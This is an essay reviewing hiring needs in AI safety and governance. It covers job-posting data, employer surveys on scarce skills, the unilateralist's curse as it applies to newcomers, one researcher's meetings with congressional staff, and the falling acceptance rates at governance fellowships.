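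Many jobs also never reach the board, some because employers fill them privately. Zurek expects senior and leadership jobs to be heavily underrepresented. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that employers often say they would love to hire people with decades of experience but may not advertise for them. One advertisement can cover several hires, and a company may post the same job twice.

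The board also reflects its editors' choices. It listed an average of 63 AI jobs a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, but the staff had also become better at finding jobs. Demand for policy skills rose after mid-2023, around the time 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its career rankings. Employers probably wanted more policy staff and the editors probably looked harder for policy jobs, but the published figures don't separate the two effects. 80,000 Hours also says that many people working on AI risk would value good communicators who know about AI, even though outreach has the fewest postings of the main skills it compares. If they are right, there is a talent gap in communication that a count of job postings would miss.

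### Managers, languages and law

80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) addresses scarcity directly by reporting on a survey of employers. The 38 respondents run organisations that work on making advanced AI go well, and they answered questions about their hiring plans, how applicants could prepare and which qualities were hardest to find. The results cover AI safety as a whole and don't include counts, so a quality described as hard to find could have been named by six respondents or thirty.

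Four profiles stood out: chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Of these, Wasil's post mentions only policy experience, and presents it as useful mainly for explaining ideas to policymakers.

The most striking difference is the absence of managers from Wasil's post. A chief of staff takes on part of a leader's work, such as running a hiring round, so that the leader can deal with something else. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* cites two surveys, its own and a grantmaker's, in which organisations struggled most to fill senior management and operations jobs. One expert said that good programme managers were much harder to find than researchers because fewer candidates were interested. Of the 349 postings in Zurek's data with titles such as "head" or "director", more than half were tagged as management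 and only 8.6% as research.

Wasil asked about areas of work, and managers don't belong to any one area, which may be why they were left out. Organizations already needed managers in 2023. Clarke notes that Rethink Priorities had recently hired a research manager, and that the lack of one had been holding back its growth. The need has probably become more pressing since then, because a team of eighty, unlike a team of five, needs an operations director.

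Employers differ on how bad the shortage is. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (2026) draws on eight accounts from senior staff, two of them from the same person, mostly at field-building or governance organisations. Several described a lack of experienced people in operations, management, communications or policy. But the leader of one small research organisation said hiring was not among its top problems, since it had recently filled its operations job through a personal recommendation.

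Two readers of that study questioned the shortage itself. One, who runs a career bootcamp, was surprised to hear of it because the bootcamp attracts relatively many accomplished professionals who want to move into fields such as AI safety. The other blamed employers for preferring insiders and failing to define what they need. If that is right, organisations could close part of the gap by learning to judge experience from outside the field. 80,000 Hours defends the preference, arguing that senior managers make decisions on their leaders' behalf and so need to understand why the organisation does what it does. This is a reasonable demand for a chief of staff but harder to justify for someone running the payroll, and 80,000 Hours says the bar is lower for such well-defined jobs.

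Wasil's post also leaves out geography. It doesn't mention any country, although the demand for Mandarin speakers and Europeans suggests that location matters. A commenter on Clarke's post noted that the same person could be highly qualified for policy development in Britain and badly underqualified for it in the US, India or China. That limits the value of any list of missing skills, including Clarke's. Knowing how the European Commission drafts its rules, for example, is little help with a bill in Congress.

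Hazell wanted lawyers, but only 44 of the 3,654 postings (1.2%) had the legal tag, and Zurek concludes that the field probably doesn't need to attract people from law. The numbers are too weak to support that conclusion. Some organisations may need only one lawyer but be unable to proceed without one. Wasil's example of an agreement to stop scaling might need a specialist in competition law, because rivals who jointly agree to hold back a product can get into legal trouble. Zurek also counted only the main skills for each job, so a job drafting AI regulation may have a policy tag but no legal tag.

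### How little is public

Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (May 2026) reviews what people had published about hiring in AI safety over roughly three years. Zurek calls Clarke's post by far the most comprehensive public post on governance hiring, but warns that much may have changed since 2023. Zurek found "close to zero" public information about the current needs of governance organisations, and was less certain about governance than about any other part of the review. The review's text doesn't mention Wasil's post, though it links to a longer list of sources.

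According to Zurek, newer unpublished data point to a high need for people who combine technical understanding with policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators. This agrees with the MATS interviews and with *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, for which BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, spoke to more than ten hiring managers. Their ideal policy lead has worked directly with government, knows the right people and can turn technical research into a clear memo. BlueDot built each profile by combining what several employers said, so this one may not match any actual vacancy.

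These sources are not independent, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. Lennart Heim commented on parts of Wasil's draft and, years later, on drafts of the technical governance review. Coefficient Giving, where Hazell worked, is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and also supports MATS. Zurek acknowledges that the whole review relies heavily on a few people and organisations that publish a lot. Several of them also train or advise job-seekers, and BlueDot follows its account of what employers want with an invitation to take its course. They may well be right about what is scarce, since they talk to employers all the time, but a shortage also increases demand for their training and advice.

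Demand for security staff is the best supported of Wasil's claims, but even that demand may not last in its present form. Zurek says that very few programmes train people for AI security and that starting more would probably be worthwhile, but that this depends on how AI changes cybersecurity work. He asks for a good forecast of that change and cites none. Anthropic's Mythos models can already do some of the work. If AI takes over routine tasks such as searching code for flaws, companies may need fewer junior analysts and more people who can decide whether to trust what the AI found.

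## The advice to newcomers and how it has held up

Wasil told newcomers to write to him even if they weren't sure they suited the work, and said he might connect them with professionals. In every area on his list, he knew people willing to talk to junior candidates with relevant skills. He also thought generalists could contribute by retraining in security.

Because Wasil saw downside risks in every area, he also told newcomers to contact people working in an area before "jumping in" and to be wary of acting on their own. He gives no examples of these risks, but one might be that a newcomer gives a senator's adviser a garbled account of extinction risk, and the adviser then refuses to see the next person who raises it.

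### Why one person's mistake can be enough

A common argument for this kind of caution is the unilateralist's curse, though Wasil does not cite it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Any of them can take a certain action alone, and each estimates its value with some error. If the action is harmful, most of them will probably see that, but it takes only one who doesn't. Suppose each of N people has a probability p of wrongly judging the action good, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them acts is then

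1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This is true even if nobody is selfish or unusually careless. The argument applies only when one person's action affects everyone, so it's a reason to hesitate before publishing a dangerous technique but not before taking a course in information security.

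Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence and reasoning first, which is close to what Wasil recommends. They can lower their own estimate, because if nobody else has acted, they may be the most optimistic person in the group. Or they can follow a majority vote even if they still disagree with it. In the example above, the majority would be wrong only if six or more of the ten people made the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 1 in 7,000.

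The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block a project. If each of ten people has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing a good project, it is blocked 65% of the time. A newcomer who consults ten insiders and gives up at the first objection therefore replaces a bias towards action with an equally large bias against it.

All these figures are correct only if people's errors are independent. If the ten people instead learned what they know from the same mentor and are always right or wrong together, the chance that someone goes ahead with a harmful plan falls from 65% to 10%, but the chance that the majority is wrong rises from 1 in 7,000 to 10%. Asking more than one of them would then add nothing, so a newcomer may learn more from three advisers who usually disagree than from ten who work in the same office.

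*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, objects to any norm of conformity. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the risk of losing funding or promotion, and that a further norm would hold back useful work. Its examples of people who did good by acting alone include Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. It recommends arguing about the specific harm an action might do instead of appealing to a general rule.

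Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record may support the mavericks, but they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. They also argue that acting alone may have done good in the past because people were far too deferential, and that the curse becomes more dangerous as this deference weakens. The case for acting alone therefore depends partly on how deferential a field already is. A commenter on the LessWrong post proposes a compromise in which people form their own opinions but consult many different ones before taking an important action. This would help preserve the independent judgement that makes consultation worthwhile.

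### The meetings in Congress

Wasil soon had to apply his own advice. In March 2023 he began working on governance projects at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), including a response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency that had requested public comments on AI accountability. He was thinking about how the government might license advanced AI systems, and wondered how policymakers would react. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue from December 2023, another forum member, hath, interviews him about what he did next.

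Before the trip, Wasil consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance, the vast majority of whom had never talked to congressional staff. Most thought such outreach was important and neglected but found the question confusing. Several encouraged him, and one fairly prominent person told him not to go. If he had asked 15 people, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly opposing a good plan, he would have had a 79% chance of hearing at least one objection. One objection was therefore weak evidence against the trip, though the person's reasons, which Wasil doesn't give, may have been good. The trip was his own idea, and CAIS approved it.

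Wasil had done little policy work before. He asked people with experience what mistakes they had made, read books about Congress, and rehearsed with policymakers he knew, asking them for blunt criticism. He also practised in lower-stakes meetings. He planned to hold a few meetings and arrange more only if those went reasonably well. This is a sensible way to limit the harm from a bad idea, and it doesn't require anyone's permission.

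Wasil sent a short email to congressional staff who handled technology policy, got many replies, and held about 50 to 70 meetings in May and June. Most were with legislative assistants and correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director. Many knew little about AI and were glad to have someone answer basic questions, such as what a large language model is or how many companies build the most advanced systems. Few had firm opinions about the risk of extinction, and some were already worried about it, though Wasil had expected them to dismiss it as science fiction. But they were mostly content to let someone else deal with it. In about one office in ten, staff said their member of Congress was considering introducing a bill or playing a central part in someone else's.

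Many staffers asked to see draft legislation, and Wasil had none. In June, the employers Clarke interviewed were also asking for policy development. Wasil later said that he should have brought a draft bill and a one-page summary, and that the response to the NTIA, at more than 20 pages, was much too long. He would also have emphasized the danger of losing control of AI more, which had been only one item in his list of threats.

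Wasil thinks most of the trip's value came from finding allies. He counted about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and could help with legislation. Others introduced him to colleagues, and in two cases to members of Congress. He also notes that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and would not have told him if he had wasted their time. The same politeness would have hidden the harm he had warned newcomers about, so he can't tell from the meetings whether he left a bad impression.

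One reader, who had tried similar work in Washington in 2018, doubted that Wasil had reached the people who mattered. Congressional committees, particularly their chairs, largely decide which bills advance, and the reader thought the least powerful offices were the easiest to get into. Wasil agreed that committees are extremely important, especially for anyone trying to pass a specific bill.

Wasil concluded that the field was spending too much effort on research and too little on talking to policymakers. He thought it was reasonable to fear that clumsy newcomers could damage existing work, but that insiders were too dismissive of new efforts and had slowed them considerably. He wanted insiders to offer tips and describe concretely what could go wrong. His own warning in March had not met that standard, because it mentioned downside risks without naming them.

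Some people had heard that the trip was unilateral. Wasil thought this description unfair, but wished he had circulated a document setting out his reasoning, the risks he saw and the people he had consulted. That passage no longer appears in the March 2026 version of the dialogue. The advice is still useful, because such a document takes a day or two of work and lets critics respond to the plan instead of rumours.

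In a later comment on the dialogue, Wasil updated his advice. He thought it was less useful to tell policymakers that AI mattered for national security, because they now accepted this. He recommended explaining specific dangers clearly and drafting legislative language or memos that make a specific request of a particular agency.

### Leaving AI companies for government

In April 2024, after several people had left OpenAI, Wasil gave more drastic advice in *Akash's Shortform*, urging people at AI companies to consider quitting to work in government and policy. He did not think everyone should leave, but he wanted all the companies' governance staff and many of their technical researchers to spend at least two hours thinking about alternatives. He argued that competition was pushing aside the companies' own governance efforts, while governments were still unsure what to do and needed people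 who could explain specific threats.

One reply raised the problem of "evaporative cooling", in which the people who care most about safety leave first, so those who remain care less on average and the company may become more reckless. Wasil agreed that this would be a concern if very many people left, but he still thought more should go, because better pay, less bureaucracy and better-informed colleagues probably keep too many safety-minded people at the companies. He thought the case for staying was stronger at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind or Anthropic, since OpenAI had just lost some safety-minded people.

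Another, more practical reply was that governments hire slowly, so there is no shame in staying at a company and doing moderately useful work until a government offer comes with a start date. This doesn't conflict with Wasil's argument, and it spares people a long gap without pay or influence.

### Many applicants and missing skills

People who followed Wasil's encouragement soon faced much more competition. GovAI's *Talent Systems Specialist* (2024), a job notice, reports that applications for each round of its fellowship, a paid training programme, rose from 300 to 1,500 in about a year. If the number of places stayed the same, the average applicant's chance fell by 80%. The notice also mentions a proliferation of AI-assisted applications, so some of the growth may have occurred because applying had become easier. In technical AI safety, MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in the summer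 of 2022 to 4.3% in the summer of 2025.

Zurek reports in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that by 2026, many AI safety research fellowships accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. She found roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy, and guesses that several hundred people complete them each year. Some of these places go to people who have already done another fellowship. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, found 13 people who had moved between GovAI's fellowship and the ERA programme.

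Yet at least a few governance fellowships accepted fewer people than they had room for, possibly, according to Zurek's review, because they couldn't find enough applicants who met the basic requirements. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,500 people apply to a programme that requires technical knowledge, government experience and a particular citizenship. If 20% have the first, 10% the second and 30% the third, and these traits are independent, only nine applicants have all three. In practice, the number could be even lower, since people who have spent years in engineering have had less time to work in government.

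Fewer people can take these jobs because policy jobs tend to be in capitals such as Washington or Brussels, and some public jobs require a security clearance or a degree in law or policy. Junior researchers also need supervision, so an organisation with few experienced staff can take only a few of them, however good they are. As a result, the field can have more beginners than its experienced staff can train.

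Programmes also turn away good people by mistake. Reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each, and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that someone is unsuited to the work. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) offers template letters that direct applicants to other ways to build their skills.

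Applying to many programmes helps less if they look for similar things. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of ten programmes has a 26% chance of getting at least one place, but an applicant who lacks what all ten want may have almost no chance at any of them.

For that reason, it's risky to leave a job to retrain. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* models someone who takes an unpaid sabbatical to prepare and apply for jobs in AI safety. It counts pay, donations and the value the person places on having an impact, all in dollars. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a sabbatical that costs $40,000 and has a 10% chance of leading to a job is worthwhile only if the new job is worth at least $400,000 more than the old one. Studying in the evenings reduces the cost, though it may also reduce the chance of success. Wasil suggested that generalists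 retrain in security but didn't estimate their chance of success.

His offer of introductions has held up better. Zurek thinks personal connections are probably the most promising way for generalists to get a first job in AI safety, since most fellowships select for research skills. But one volunteer can't make introductions for 1,500 people, and those who already know someone in the field have an advantage.

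### What employers suggest

The 38 leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours in 2025 were more encouraging than the acceptance rates. Conor Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports that one to three years of general policy experience is enough to start having an impact in an AI policy job. Several respondents said that, except for technical research jobs, someone with that much experience in a relevant skill may need only a short course or fellowship to learn enough about AI. This helps young civil servants more than students, who first have to find a policy job elsewhere.

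The respondents also strongly recommended publishing work, such as blog posts, videos or software, because employers need evidence that an applicant can do the job and takes initiative. A reviewer who spends only a few minutes on an application may find a good public memo more persuasive than a list of courses. The respondents also advised people to attend events and get to know others in the field, especially in Washington.

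Newcomers can get some policy experience before anyone hires them. Barnes lists reading, building relationships, learning how legislation works and contributing to public consultations. Responding to a consultation carries little risk of the kind Wasil warned about, since the agency has asked for comments and can ignore a bad one. Wasil's own route to Congress began with a consultation response to the NTIA.
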